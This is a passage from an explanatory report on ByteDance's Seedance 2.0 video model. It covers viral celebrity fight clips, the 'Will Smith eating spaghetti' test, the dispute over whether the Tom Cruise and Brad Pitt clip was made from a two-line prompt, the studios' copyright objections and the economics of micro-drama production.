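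EssentiallySports calls the clip with the girl a ByteDance demonstration and criticises ByteDance, a company worth more than $330 billion, for using James to show off its product. But the article shows the clip only in a post by CN Wire, an X account that covers Chinese markets, so an ordinary user may have made it. In that case, ByteDance would still be responsible for letting its model generate James, but it would not have chosen him as an advertisement. As of 9 February, EssentiallySports had found no sign that James had taken action against ByteDance.

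### Cats, kung fu masters and superheroes

Cats beating Godzilla is the same joke as a schoolboy beating James, with a bigger difference in size. Lu's other examples are more evenly matched. Ip Man, the kung fu master from a popular film series, fights Iron Man, and Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, faces the giant Japanese superhero Ultraman. CN Wire's thread also had Sun Wukong fighting Captain America. The clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which appeared later that week, similarly matched two actors.

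Children have long argued about which hero would win fights like these. Studios rarely make them because different companies own the characters and would have to agree on a film. A Seedance user could just type both names, at least until ByteDance tightened its filters. The clips also appeal to fans of both characters, and a viewer abroad who has never heard of Ip Man can still enjoy watching someone fight Iron Man.

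The format was easy to copy because a short description of a clip is almost a usable prompt. In Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Deep Evaluation* (2026), first published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the reviewer made a "Cat vs. Godzilla" video and a kung fu fight against Iron Man simply because both were popular.

By 23 February, the fights in Western feeds featured different characters. TechRadar's *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to* (2026) lists rematches between Neo and Agent Smith from *The Matrix*, Marvel's Doctor Strange battling DC's Superman, and the cast of *The Office* meeting Iron Man. These characters all come from American films, comics and television, whereas several of Lu's earlier examples put a Chinese hero against a foreign one. This is only one reviewer's feed, but it suggests that creators had adapted the format for Western viewers within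 about two weeks.

### Will Smith and the spaghetti

*Is Hollywood cooked?*, published by the Indian retailer Croma, mentions clips of the actor Will Smith with a giant spaghetti monster. The clips refer to a 2023 video that people had come to use as an informal test of video models.

On 23 March 2023, a Reddit user called chaindrop posted a clip made with ModelScope, an early text-to-video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using the prompt "Will Smith eating spaghetti". According to Know Your Meme's *AI Will Smith Eating Spaghetti*, a copy posted on Twitter (now X) on 27 March got more than 4.9 million views within four days.

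People shared the early AI video of Will Smith eating spaghetti because it was horrible. Dawn's *AI has finally perfected Will Smith 'eating spaghetti'* (2025) describes a blurry Smith with jerky movements, a bulging forehead and eyes too far apart. Tangermann noted in *The Newest "Will Smith Eating Spaghetti" Video...*, an article about a later version with chewing noises, that the model also seemed unable to separate Smith's body from the pasta.

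The clip became a test because anyone could type the same four words into a new model and compare the results. When OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, people immediately asked for its version of the clip, and one such post had 1.3 million views. Smith then posted a real video of himself eating spaghetti and pretended it was AI-generated. Some users shared it without the context to trick others into thinking a model had made it.

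A person eating spaghetti is difficult for a video model to generate. IBTimes UK's *Why the Will Smith Spaghetti Test Became AI's Strangest Benchmark* (2026) explains that noodles stretch, overlap and mix with sauce, while a hand must bring a fork to the mouth. The person's face must stay the same while they chew. A model that gets all of this right has probably improved at many other scenes.

But the test was no longer much of a challenge for video models by the time people tried it on Seedance 2.0. Google's Veo 3 had produced a convincing version in May 2025, although the pasta sounded oddly crunchy, and Dawn considered the scene solved that July. On 11 February 2026, the X user Anand Mekala posted Seedance 2.0's version and called it "Mind Blowing!" It may well have been the best so far, but Veo 3 had already done much the same thing.

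Seedance's version also stood out because its main rivals no longer generated the scene. When Mashable tried to recreate it for *How AI Will Smith eats spaghetti in 2026* (2026), both Sora and Veo 3.1 refused. OpenAI and Google had strictly limited the use of real people's likenesses, so the refusals don't show how well their models would have done. The test now depends partly on which companies are willing to generate a famous actor without permission.

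The test was never a rigorous benchmark. It has no agreed score, users can post the best of many attempts, and every developer knows the prompt well enough to prepare for it. It works best for spotting obvious failures, which the leading models no longer produced.

The spaghetti monster joke also went back to at least March 2023, when one Twitter user generated Smith eating a spaghetti monster and another made the spaghetti eat Smith. By 2026 a model could turn the idea into something like an action film, so people combined the old spaghetti test with the new fashion for fights.

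### What a fight or a dunk demands of the model

Contact between bodies is difficult for AI video because both have to react at the right moment. Everypixel Journal's *Seedance 2.0, That Went Viral, Got Sued, and Came Back on Top* describes the usual mistakes, such as an impact that comes too early, a reaction that comes too late, or a hand that passes through a table for three frames. In basketball, the ball also has to leave the hand, hit the floor and return at a believable speed. On its sales page, Dreamina's *AI Basketball Video Generator*, ByteDance promises that Seedance 2.0 has better jump timing, "dribble physics" and body coordination, which earlier models often got wrong.

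Fast motion is harder to generate because arms and legs change position a lot from one frame to the next, but it also makes mistakes harder for viewers to see. If a hand passes through the ball for three frames, the error lasts about an eighth of a second at normal film speed, and few people watching on a phone would notice.

Keeping a face consistent is especially important when the face is famous. If James turns away or a raised arm hides his face, he has to look like the same man when he comes back into view, because viewers know his face well enough to notice a small change. They are probably much more forgiving of a cat punching Godzilla, since they have no real example to compare it with.

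The QbitAI reviewer tested this with a photo of martial artists and a prompt that called for dialogue, a confrontation and several shots. The two leads' faces stayed stable through large movements and changes of camera angle. The model was uneven, though. In the same review, an animated doughnut ran backwards when the prompt called for it to roll, jump and slide.

Everypixel Journal attributes the better movement to training that penalised physically implausible motion. This is plausible, but ByteDance has not confirmed it. Cheng Zi reports a simpler explanation from an unnamed ByteDance employee, who said the team chose films with a lot of running and jumping and also recorded video games. Both explanations could be true, and the second would help explain why the model did so well with fights and sport.

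The match-up format also avoided several of the model's weaknesses. Besides trouble lip-syncing several speakers, ByteDance acknowledged on launch day that the model struggled to keep several subjects consistent and to reproduce text. A typical match-up has two main characters, little conversation and hardly any writing apart from the lettering on a basketball shirt. People probably chose these scenes because they were fun rather than to work around the model's limitations.

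### From Jimeng to X

Most of the clips came from users in China, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. Other people soon shared them on Western social media. Among the posts that PetaPixel collected, the sword fight by the entrepreneur YangGuang appeared on 7 February with a Chinese caption. The next day an account called awesome_visuals was sharing "another great example" in English. On 9 February WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, posted a clip and asked its followers what to test next.

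CN Wire posted its clips that same Monday for an audience interested in Chinese companies. It tagged Kuaishou and cited "feedback from the tech community" that Seedance had better camera movement and consistency than Kling or Sora. Two days later, the X account el.cine shared a clip captioned "AI made this in 20s", a post reproduced in nss magazine's *We thought it was a movie but it's Seedance 2.0* (2026). Lu says only that generation took less than a minute, and neither figure includes time spent in the queue.

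The people behind these accounts had reasons to be enthusiastic. An entrepreneur was pleased with a new tool, a vendor wanted customers, and a market account had news that could move share prices. Many foreign viewers therefore first saw the model through people with an interest in AI or in Chinese technology shares, though that doesn't make the clips fake.

Users could download clips without a watermark, which made them easier to repost and harder to trace. A film fan in London might see a fight scene on an English-language account that had copied it from another account, with no sign of who made it. The lack of attribution may also explain why a basketball clip on CN Wire looked like an official ByteDance demonstration.

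AFP's *AI videos create buzz for ByteDance after US TikTok deal* (2026) reported on 9 February that Seedance footage was "already flooding social networks worldwide". There is no count to support this claim. The most specific figure comes from Lu, who reported that several demonstration videos had passed one million views. That is a large audience for a tool few people could use, but the dreadful spaghetti clip had reached nearly five million views in four days in 2023. The number of different clips may have been more unusual than the audience for any one of them. TechRadar's reviewer, writing two weeks after AFP, called the amount of Seedance content "almost unprecedented".

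Lu reports that some Chinese commentators called the foreign rush to use the model a "reverse export". Customers abroad were trying to get into a Chinese app that ByteDance had not offered them, whereas a company normally takes its product abroad and tries to find customers.

### Guides and resold accounts

CyberLink's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 in the US* (2026) describes what a foreigner needed to use the model. The cheapest option was a seven-day Jimeng membership for 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents. But the buyer also needed a Douyin account that allowed logins from other regions, and had to pay through the Chinese service Alipay. CyberLink sells video software and its guide also promotes an alternative, so it had a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Still, these were real obstacles for someone who couldn't read Chinese.

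Resellers could charge far more than the membership cost because they were mainly selling a Chinese account and a working payment method. Lu reports that some users said they were willing to pay a premium. According to Cheng Zi, Jimeng soon let subscribers who bought credits move ahead in the queue, so the credits were valuable too.

The sellers' claim to have made more than $8,000 in two days is possible at these prices. At $20 an account, for example, it would take more than 400 customers. A seller with a large following on X or a busy chat group might find that many in a weekend, but most people couldn't. For comparison, $8,000 would buy about 185 of Jimeng's most expensive monthly memberships at the official price. It is unclear whether "made" meant profit or total sales, and claims of high demand also serve as advertising.

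In February, a small group of foreign users had found a way into the Chinese apps and was making clips, including some of the Sun Wukong fights that Lu saw on X and YouTube. A much larger group was watching and sharing clips and asking how to get access.

### "It's happening fast"

Elon Musk, who owns X, replied "It's happening fast" to a post praising Seedance 2.0. Reuters' *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral as China looks for second DeepSeek moment* (2026) quotes the reply but doesn't identify the post or its author. Musk had replied by 17:32 Beijing time on 12 February (15:02 in India), when an Indian news site published the Reuters story. El.cine's post from the previous day is one of many that fit the description. Nobody seems to have reported how many people saw the reply.

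Reuters opened its story by saying the model had "already impressed the likes of Elon Musk". That goes further than Musk's reply, which didn't mention Seedance, ByteDance or China, or say the clip was good. The "it" in his reply could mean AI video, AI in general or the disruption of film-making.

Musk's reply, "It's happening fast", is best understood as a remark about the pace of AI, which he often commented on at the time. Ten days before the Reuters story, Ma (2026) reported a stronger example in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another*: Musk saw the network, Moltbook, as the beginning of "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes uncontrollable.

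Musk's reply still implied a compliment. He was responding to praise and did not disagree, and people don't usually comment on the speed of progress when a demonstration looks bad. Even mild approval of a rival was notable, because his AI company's Grok could also generate video. But the reply is weak evidence of Seedance 2.0's quality, since Musk gave no sign of having used it and didn't compare it with anything.

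The venture capitalist Inaki Berenguer had made a similar but clearer comment to AFP on 9 February: "This category is moving incredibly fast. And China seems to be ahead." Musk's reply resembles the first sentence, but many retellings treated it as if he had said the second one too.

### How the reply changed in retelling

LatestLY's *What Is Seedance 2.0?* (2026), an Indian article from launch day, quotes the reply correctly in its text. But its summary describes Musk as "noting the 'fast' pace of China's AI development". Only the word "fast" is in quotation marks there, and the website added the reference to China.

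Wallstreetcn's *"The pace of development is astonishing!" Musk praised Seedance 2.0*, published on the same day, gives several versions of the remark. The text quotes "It's happening fast" and states that Musk did not discuss technical details. The headline turns the reply into an exclamation, and a later passage puts the words "too rapid pace of development" in quotation marks. The article also calls the reply a retweet, which would mean Musk shared the post with his followers, but Reuters says only that he replied.

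Some of this may come from translation. The English version of the Wallstreetcn article is a machine translation, and the Chinese phrase 太快了 literally means "too fast" but is also an ordinary way to say "so fast!" YangGuang used it in the second sense on 7 February, in the delighted post about the sword fight. If Wallstreetcn's Chinese text used the same phrase, its readers may have seen excitement where the English version suggests alarm. In the English version of the QbitAI review, Musk "praises it angrily", which is probably a literal translation of Chinese slang for enthusiastic praise.

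The mistake also appeared in English as a direct quotation. TinyFish, in a short news item about the launch, quotes Musk as saying "This is happening too fast." The added "too" turns his three-word observation into a warning. The item also cites Chinese analysts, so its writer may have translated the quotation back into English from a Chinese report.

Investors had already pushed up Chinese media shares on Monday 9 February, before Musk replied, and AFP had reported the worldwide spread of the clips the same day. The timing therefore doesn't strongly support Wallstreetcn's claim that Musk took the model from technical circles to a wider audience of investors and product enthusiasts. His reply probably introduced Seedance to some people, but it had a clearer effect on the press, which could now attach a famous American name to a Chinese product that most of its readers couldn't use.

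## The Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight clip

Seedance 2.0's best-known clip in the West was a 15-second video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director, posted it on X with a caption that began, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2." Robinson added that if the people who call Hollywood "cooked", meaning finished, are right, those people may be cooked too.

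The clip was a good fake fight, but its caption made it seem to show that anyone could now produce a stunt sequence with two film stars by typing a couple of sentences. Much of the alarm that followed depended on that claim, which a software developer soon argued was false.

### Fifteen seconds on a rooftop

Kotaku dates the post to 10 February, but the copy embedded in its article is dated 11 February. *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted* (Stenzel, 2026) gives the day as Tuesday, which was the 10th. Time zones explain the difference, since late Tuesday evening in the United States was already Wednesday morning in Dublin. Either way, Robinson had the model before its official launch on 12 February, when ByteDance was offering it only in China. It isn't clear how he got access.

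The clip shows two men in dark clothing facing each other on a rubble-strewn rooftop, with a city skyline and a sunset behind them, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out, But ByteDance Says it is Curbing AI Video* (2026). They trade punches and duck, and Cruise ends the fight with a roundhouse kick, according to mxdwn. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) mentions sweeping camera angles, crisp sound effects and haunting music. RedShark News' *Seedance 2 AI Seriously Spooks Hollywood, Draws Condemnation* describes a small "AI Generated" notice in the bottom right-hand corner as barely noticeable.

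Robinson soon posted a second fight in a similar setting, this time with dialogue. Pitt accuses Cruise of killing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Cruise replies that Epstein knew too much. Some reports treat the two clips as one. The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) attributes the Epstein scene to the two-line prompt, but Robinson's caption about that prompt was on the first clip.

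The first clip had 1.3 million views within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*. Stenzel put the count at more than 1.4 million on the evening of 13 February, and TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* reported 1.7 million the following week. The Epstein clip had over 3 million views by 13 February. Deseret News wrote that the fight had drawn "millions of views", probably counting both clips or including copies on other accounts.

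### "It's likely over for us"

Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, shared the first clip with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* credits this post with making the video go viral.

Reese explained his reasoning in further posts. Very soon, he wrote, one person at a computer would be able to "create a movie indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". The film's quality would still depend on that person, but if they had Christopher Nolan's talent and taste, the result would be "tremendous". Reese expected someone like that to come along quickly. He also argued that Hollywood has long kept young and poor people away from the means to make films, so people with no money who want to impress the industry will use AI tools, and a few of those people will be brilliant.

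On this argument, a studio's main advantage is that it can pay for stars, crews and locations, and a cheap video generator removes much of that advantage. Talented people would still matter but would no longer need a studio. Reese also gave The New York Times a gloomier reason for concern, that an AI screenplay would cost less than one of his. This second argument leaves far less room for a gifted writer than the first.

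Some readers apparently took "it's over" as flippant or enthusiastic. On 12 February Reese wrote that he was "terrified", that people he loved faced losing their careers, and that the clip scared him because it was so professional.

Reese's argument is weakest where it moves from a 15-second clip to a whole film. A two-hour film would need at least 480 15-second clips, or 240 with the 30-second limit that Seedance 2.5 introduced in July. At ByteDance's April price, generating two hours of footage would cost only about $1,000, or about $10,000 if one attempt in ten was usable. Keeping the performances, the story and the look of each location consistent across hundreds of shots would be much harder, and a single rooftop fight is no evidence that anyone could do it.

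Robinson made a narrower prediction. He told The Times that he had made the clip "as a dumb joke", but that many people were ignoring what was coming. He asked why a Marvel production would spend seven months simulating water when a prompt could generate something comparable in minutes. To replace that work, a model only has to generate single convincing shots, which visual effects companies already sell to studios. If the caption was accurate, the clip threatened those companies more immediately than it threatened screenwriters.

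### Film-makers who disagreed

The actor Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial-arts film *Shang-Chi*, thought the fighting was terrible. Tilly (2026), in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*, quotes him as saying that anyone who had ever watched a martial-arts film would know it. Liu has performed this kind of choreography, so his opinion of it should probably count for more than a screenwriter's.

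No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* was more generous. It found the lighting and fluid movement startlingly close to a big studio film, but considered the scene an easy one, with two men in black on a boring roof in a nondescript city. Other reporters' descriptions support the point about the setting, since Stenzel took it for a Los Angeles overpass and Ortutay called it a post-apocalyptic wasteland. Famous landmarks or ordinary clothes would have given viewers more to check. The article also argued that AI often gets 90% of the way quickly and then struggles with the rest, and its writer wanted to see AI sustain a story for five minutes before worrying.

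Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, wasn't worried about her job either. She wrote on Bluesky that people with unlimited creative power were mostly making fan fiction, "almost like the original ideas are the hardest part". Reese also thought that the tool needed a talented user, so they disagreed mainly about how soon such a person would appear.

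In a post on the film-makers' site Stage 32, Young argued that audiences cared about the fight because they had followed Cruise and Pitt for decades, and that nobody would have reported the same fight between strangers. Young is probably right about the publicity, but that doesn't settle whether the technology was impressive, since a fight between two unknown men would have been almost as difficult to generate.

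### Peterson's green-screen footage

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, didn't believe the caption. On his website, Shokunin Studio, he argued that Robinson had used video-to-video generation, in which the model takes movement from existing footage. Pajiba quotes him calling it a "bog standard" workflow, with pictures of Cruise and Pitt supplied for the faces.

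Peterson's main evidence was footage of two stuntmen fighting in front of a green screen. He wrote that he had found it within ten seconds on Seedance's website, in a demonstration of an anime-style fight, and that the choreography was the same as in Robinson's clip. He then published a comparison of the two videos on YouTube.

If Peterson is right, the stuntmen choreographed and performed the fight, and a camera crew filmed it from several angles. Robinson, or whoever made the clip, then uploaded that footage and asked the model to turn the men into Cruise and Pitt and put them on a ruined rooftop. The model would have generated the faces, clothes, buildings, light and probably the sound. But the timing of the punches and the camera movement, which people found so impressive, would have come from the footage.

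The caption could still be literally true, because a person can type two lines and also upload a video. But Robinson later asked his critics, "Should I be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button?", which implies that he had done nothing else. Many journalists understood him that way. The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood’s Worst Nightmare* reported that AI had produced the video "in its entirety".

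If the clip was made video-to-video, it would also be weaker evidence for Reese's prediction. The lone film-maker he predicted would still need stunt performers and someone to film them, or would have to use another crew's footage. Effects artists and set builders would have more reason to worry than stunt performers.

The press mostly sided with Peterson, with varying confidence. Kotaku wrote that the clip was "probably" existing footage with the faces replaced and a new background added. The television writer David Slack called it "a con". The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI* found the side-by-side comparison convincing, but its writer couldn't find the stunt footage on Seedance's site, where many links were broken, and wondered whether the reference videos were behind a paywall.

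The site may not have belonged to ByteDance. Neither Kotaku nor The A.V. Club gives its address, and resellers also publish Seedance demonstrations to attract customers. Neither publication reports when the stunt footage went online. Robinson could have used it if it was there before 10 February, but if it appeared later, someone could have made it from his clip, since a user can also upload a finished fight and ask for two stuntmen in front of a green screen.

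A third possibility is that the model was trained on the stunt footage and reproduced the fight from a short description. In that case Robinson's caption would be accurate, but the choreography would still be the stuntmen's. This seems the least likely explanation, because the model would have had to reproduce a long series of moves in the right order.

### Whether two lines could have been enough

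Peterson thought it very unlikely that a short prompt could produce a full fight from several angles. He concluded that someone had generated a separate clip for each angle and joined them. But Seedance 2.0 can produce several shots in one generation, and Robinson's clip was exactly the maximum length of a generation. Even if the model copied existing footage, a single edited reference video could have supplied all the angles.

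ByteDance's launch announcement includes a comparable fight, a duel in a bamboo forest, which ByteDance Seed labels as text-to-video. However, the prompt is a long paragraph, and the company could choose its best result.

ByteDance's later tests suggest that such results weren't extremely rare. *Seedance 2.0* reports that evaluators scored text-to-video clips from 1 to 5 for motion, and that 67% of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 4, compared with 28% for Kling 3.0 and about 7% each for Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. These are the company's own figures, and they cover many kinds of scene besides fights. But they help explain why someone used to other video models might not have believed Robinson's claim.

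Independent users also got a lot from short prompts. In *Seedance 2.0 Is Peak AI Video. We Tested It. Send Help* (2026), an episode of the podcast *AI For Humans*, one of the hosts describes making about a dozen clips. For one, he supplied two still images and asked for an argument in which a woman slaps a man and walks away. The model added a dramatic cut at the slap that he hadn't requested. For another, he asked for *Game of Thrones* with characters from *Friends*. The result showed the actor Neil Patrick Harris on a throne, speaking in a recognisable voice, although the host hadn't asked for Harris or uploaded any audio.

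TechRadar describes a comedy sequence that a digital creator called Gwinn made from one still image and descriptions of the action in each shot. Seedance generated most of the dialogue, and Gwinn sometimes adjusted a line and ran the prompt again. These clips show that the model routinely produced shots, cuts and sounds that users hadn't specified. The closest test of Robinson's claim would be a photorealistic fist fight made from two lines of text, and none of the clips is one.

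The dates also count against Peterson's theory. On 9 February, at least a day before Robinson's post, ByteDance had said it would stop accepting real people as main references. Peterson's workflow needed pictures of two famous actors and footage of two stuntmen, so the new limits should have blocked it. Robinson may have made the clip earlier or found access that the limits didn't cover, but typing the actors' names would have been simpler.

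Robinson's other clips also complicate the stunt-footage explanation. Within days he had posted the Epstein fight, a battle between the two actors and a robot, and one between Pitt and a sword-wielding "zombie ninja". If each had new choreography, each would have needed its own stunt footage. But he could have reused parts of the first clip as a reference, and nobody seems to have compared the later fights with the green-screen video.

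Peterson also pointed out that the punches don't land, which No Film School's writer noticed too and found funny. Stunt performers miss on purpose to avoid hurting each other, and Peterson thought AI characters would have no reason to. But a model that learns from films learns what film fights look like, including the misses, so the missed punches are consistent with either explanation.

The lack of obvious errors doesn't help much either. Peterson had seen the usual mistakes in other Seedance demonstrations and was suspicious because this clip had none. But Robinson could have posted the best of several attempts, and he didn't give the number in his caption. He was also experienced, having directed a music video with footage made entirely with AI, according to shots' *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death*.

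Robinson stood by his account. The Times, which interviewed him in March, reported that he typed two lines, waited a few minutes and reacted to the result with "Oh shit". Neither he nor ByteDance seems to have answered Peterson directly. Robinson also doesn't seem to have published the prompt with a record of any files he uploaded, which would settle the matter.

Robinson almost certainly used Seedance 2.0, since even Peterson accepts that. He could plausibly have used only two lines of text, because the model could do similar things, but he hasn't proved it. The only serious evidence against him is the clip's resemblance to the stunt footage, but this can't show that he copied the footage until it has a date and a confirmed source. Slack's charge of a "con" goes further than the evidence allows, and so do the articles that treated the caption as established fact.

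### The handheld camera

Peterson also took the clip's camera movement as a sign of real footage. He wrote that AI tools do a poor job of imitating such movement, "especially handheld shaky cam". A handheld camera sways and jolts with the person carrying it, and nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so a model has to keep the whole scene consistent while the viewpoint moves unpredictably. Peterson admitted that Seedance 2.0 was newer and more reliable than other models, but he still suspected real footage.

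This was a reasonable suspicion in February, but it wasn't proof, because editors can add shake to a steady shot afterwards. Not all reporters saw a shaky camera in the clip, and The New York Times and No Film School both called the camera work "sweeping".

By late 2026 the claim was out of date as a general rule. ByteDance Seed introduced Seedance 2.5 in July with a "one-take handheld gimbal tracking shot", generated from text alone, that follows a singer from a dressing room to the stage. A gimbal steadies the camera, so this is an easier case than shaky cam. Another demonstration is closer to what Peterson had in mind. The user uploads a video of someone making breakfast and prompts the model to keep the people and actions but change the camera work, including a handheld close-up that whips sideways to follow the cook's hands.

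These are selected company demonstrations of a later model, so they can't show what Seedance 2.0 could do for Robinson. But they do mean that a handheld look is no longer a good reason to assume that someone filmed a scene. The same announcement also advertises the method that Peterson believed had been used, without disclosure, to make the Cruise and Pitt clip. In one example, the model takes green-screen footage of a footballer and adds a training ground, a locker room and an international match with opposing players.

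### How the quarrel spread the clip

Robinson's first post gained only about 300,000 views between 13 February and TheWrap's article the following week, even though major newspapers were covering the story by then. Many people must have seen the fight in news reports or in copies, such as one that the X account FearBuck posted on 11 February. The arguments therefore probably spread the clip further than the post's view count suggests.

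Each new objection gave journalists a reason to show the clip again. Reese's alarm made it a story about jobs, the studios' objections made it one about copyright, and Peterson's challenge made it one about a possible hoax. Peterson's challenge also gave people who had already seen the clip a reason to watch it more closely and check whether the punches landed. Even articles that called the clip a sham had to show it to readers in order to debunk it.

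TheWrap argued that the studios stood to gain from the uproar. They were about to negotiate with Hollywood's unions, and attacking ByteDance let them present themselves as defenders of creative workers. ByteDance was also an easier target than OpenAI, which already had a partnership with Disney. The studios had mostly pressed OpenAI in private over Sora 2, but they criticised ByteDance publicly within days.

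The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, accused ByteDance on 12 February of using American copyrighted works "on a massive scale" and told it to stop. The next day, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. That complaint fits Robinson's clip better, because the clip copies two actors and no obvious studio character. IBC reported that Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney's characters. Paramount sent its own letter that weekend. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but RTÉ noted that it didn't specify how. Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony then sent letters too. On 20 February the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios'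 *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA demanded "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list the steps it had taken. ByteDance paused the global release in March. No court ruling or public settlement seems to have followed, and Robinson and Peterson's disagreement over how the clip was made remains unresolved.

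## The judgment that the clips looked like real production footage

Jan-Willem Blom of the creative studio Videostate told the BBC that Seedance 2.0 was the first model whose output didn't just look good "for AI". He said it "looks straight out of a real production pipeline" (*The Chinese AI app sending Hollywood into a panic*, 2026, republished by Ada Derana).

A production pipeline is the series of steps that turns a script into a finished film or programme. It usually runs from storyboards and shooting through editing, visual effects and sound to colour grading, in which a specialist adjusts the colours so that the shots match. Each department passes on its work in a form that the next one can still change. Duncan McWilliam, who founded the effects company Outpost VFX, argued in a Science and Technology Daily article that these handoffs are also the system's weakness, because each department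 works from its own understanding of the film and information gets lost on the way.

Blom's remark is about how the clips look. It doesn't establish whether Seedance 2.0 would be useful in a production pipeline. A producer would also need the tool to deliver the next 200 shots and to change details in a single shot, such as a coat the director dislikes.

The film school Curious Refuge tested Seedance 2.0 before its global release. Its review, *Is Seedance 2.0 Overhyped?*, praises the sense of weight in running and falling bodies, as well as a shot of a vehicle crashing through debris that would normally need a large effects team. The reviewers called Seedance 2.0 the best model yet, but they didn't think the quality was good enough for a professional project. The school teaches AI film-making and had good reason to be enthusiastic, so its reservations deserve some weight.

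### Kwok and Tang

David Kwok, who runs the Singapore animation studio Tiny Island Productions, was most impressed by the action scenes. He told the BBC that using the model was almost like having a cinematographer "specialising in action films assisting you". A cinematographer is in charge of the camera and lighting, so Kwok was crediting the model with choosing how to film a fight as well as making the fight convincing.

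ByteDance's own tests partly support him. In *Seedance 2.0*, evaluators scored clips that started from a supplied picture, which is how a studio with its own character designs would probably work. Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.63 out of 5 for the motion in combat effects, compared with 2.25 for Kling 3.0, but only 2.71 for advanced camera movement, where the two models tied.

Tang, the AI video creator, said a one-minute video now took her half a day instead of three or four days, which made her six to eight times faster. She told Sixth Tone that the model showed "a qualitative leap in visual understanding", which she saw in the dialogue and performances as well as the camera work and effects. But she was comparing Seedance with older AI tools, so her estimate doesn't show how much time it would save a crew with cameras and actors.

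All three had something to gain. A creative studio like Blom's can use a cheaper tool to serve its clients, at least until the clients start using it themselves. Kwok said AI of this quality would let companies like his make films they couldn't otherwise afford. Tang worked closely with Jimeng, although she also expected the model to hurt part of her business. They may still be right, and people who make video for a living are better judges of it than most. But the BBC had found people who hoped to use the tool, and someone whose work it might replace, such as a stunt coordinator, might have answered differently.

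### $1,750 an episode

Kwok's best example was the micro-drama, a low-budget serial made for phones. He said a typical one has a budget of roughly $140,000 for as many as 80 episodes, each under two minutes long. With 80 episodes, that is about $1,750 per episode, or a little under $900 a minute if each runs for nearly two minutes.

Budgets this small rule out most stories. According to Kwok, micro-dramas have stuck to romance and family drama because those need fewer effects. A crew can film a breakup in a borrowed flat, but science fiction needs an effects team, period drama needs sets and costumes, and action needs stunt performers and rehearsal time. He expected AI to make those three genres possible.

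The arithmetic supports him. At ByteDance's April price of about 1 yuan per second, two minutes of generated footage cost about $17. Even if a producer threw away nine takes out of ten, generating a whole episode would cost about $170, a tenth of the budget. A producer who filmed the actors and generated only the dragon would spend even less.

By the end of the year, some producers had gone much further than Kwok suggested. The Beijing News, in *AI长片做出来了，还需算清成本账* (2026), cites people in the industry who say that teams of three to eight can make some AI short dramas in 7 to 14 days, and that experienced teams can do it for as little as 15,000 to 20,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $3,000). The cheapest dramas are probably shorter than 80 episodes or made with cheaper models than Seedance. At Seedance's April price, generating every second of an 80-episode serial just once would cost about 9,600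 yuan, which would leave very little for second attempts, let alone wages.

Short-drama crews were also shrinking. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and effects artists helping build systems that can script, storyboard, generate and revise short dramas.

Production had become cheaper, but in September TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* ("The AI short-drama market has peaked, and Seedance is starting to cut prices") reported that the companies competing in this market were not making money. In the first half of the year, Seedance had needed almost no selling, and customers had hardly any bargaining power. Kwok was right that small firms could now afford action and science fiction, but all their competitors could too.

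### What a production needs besides good looks

The first requirement is consistency between shots. The heroine of a serial needs the same face in episode 60 as in episode 1, while a viral clip only has to stay consistent for 15 seconds. Seedance 2.0 was good at this but not reliable. In ByteDance's test of how closely a clip matches its starting image, 91% of clips scored at least 3 out of 5, but only 39% scored 4 or more. Kling 3.0 had almost as large a share scoring at least 3, so this was one of Seedance's smallest leads. Scenes with groups of people were harder for every model.

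A production also needs to change one detail and keep the rest. If a director likes a shot but wants the blue coat to be red, an effects team working with 3D models can recolour the coat and render the shot again. Changing only the prompt produces a new take, in which the actor may turn her head differently or drop the gesture the director liked. Seedance 2.0 could edit existing clips, a feature meant to solve this problem, but ByteDance conceded that complex edits still needed work.

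Resolution was the most obvious obstacle in February. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and a 4K frame has nine times as many. Curious Refuge found that the footage looked amazing on a phone, but a closer look showed soft edges, warped faces and background crowds with almost no detail. Upscaling doesn't help much with such crowds, because the program has to invent the faces. The reviewers also complained of limited colour depth, meaning the files recorded too few shades. This makes it hard to match a generated shot to camera footage during grading.

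Finally, a distributor will want to know that nobody can sue over the film. The Motion Picture Association's letter, which Axios obtained, alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement" of its members' intellectual property. The dispute was still unresolved in the spring, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also covered clips made through other companies' software. This uncertainty need not stop someone from posting a parody on X, but it could be reason enough for a studio about to sell a series to a broadcaster to avoid the tool, however good the footage looks.

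### The 90% claim

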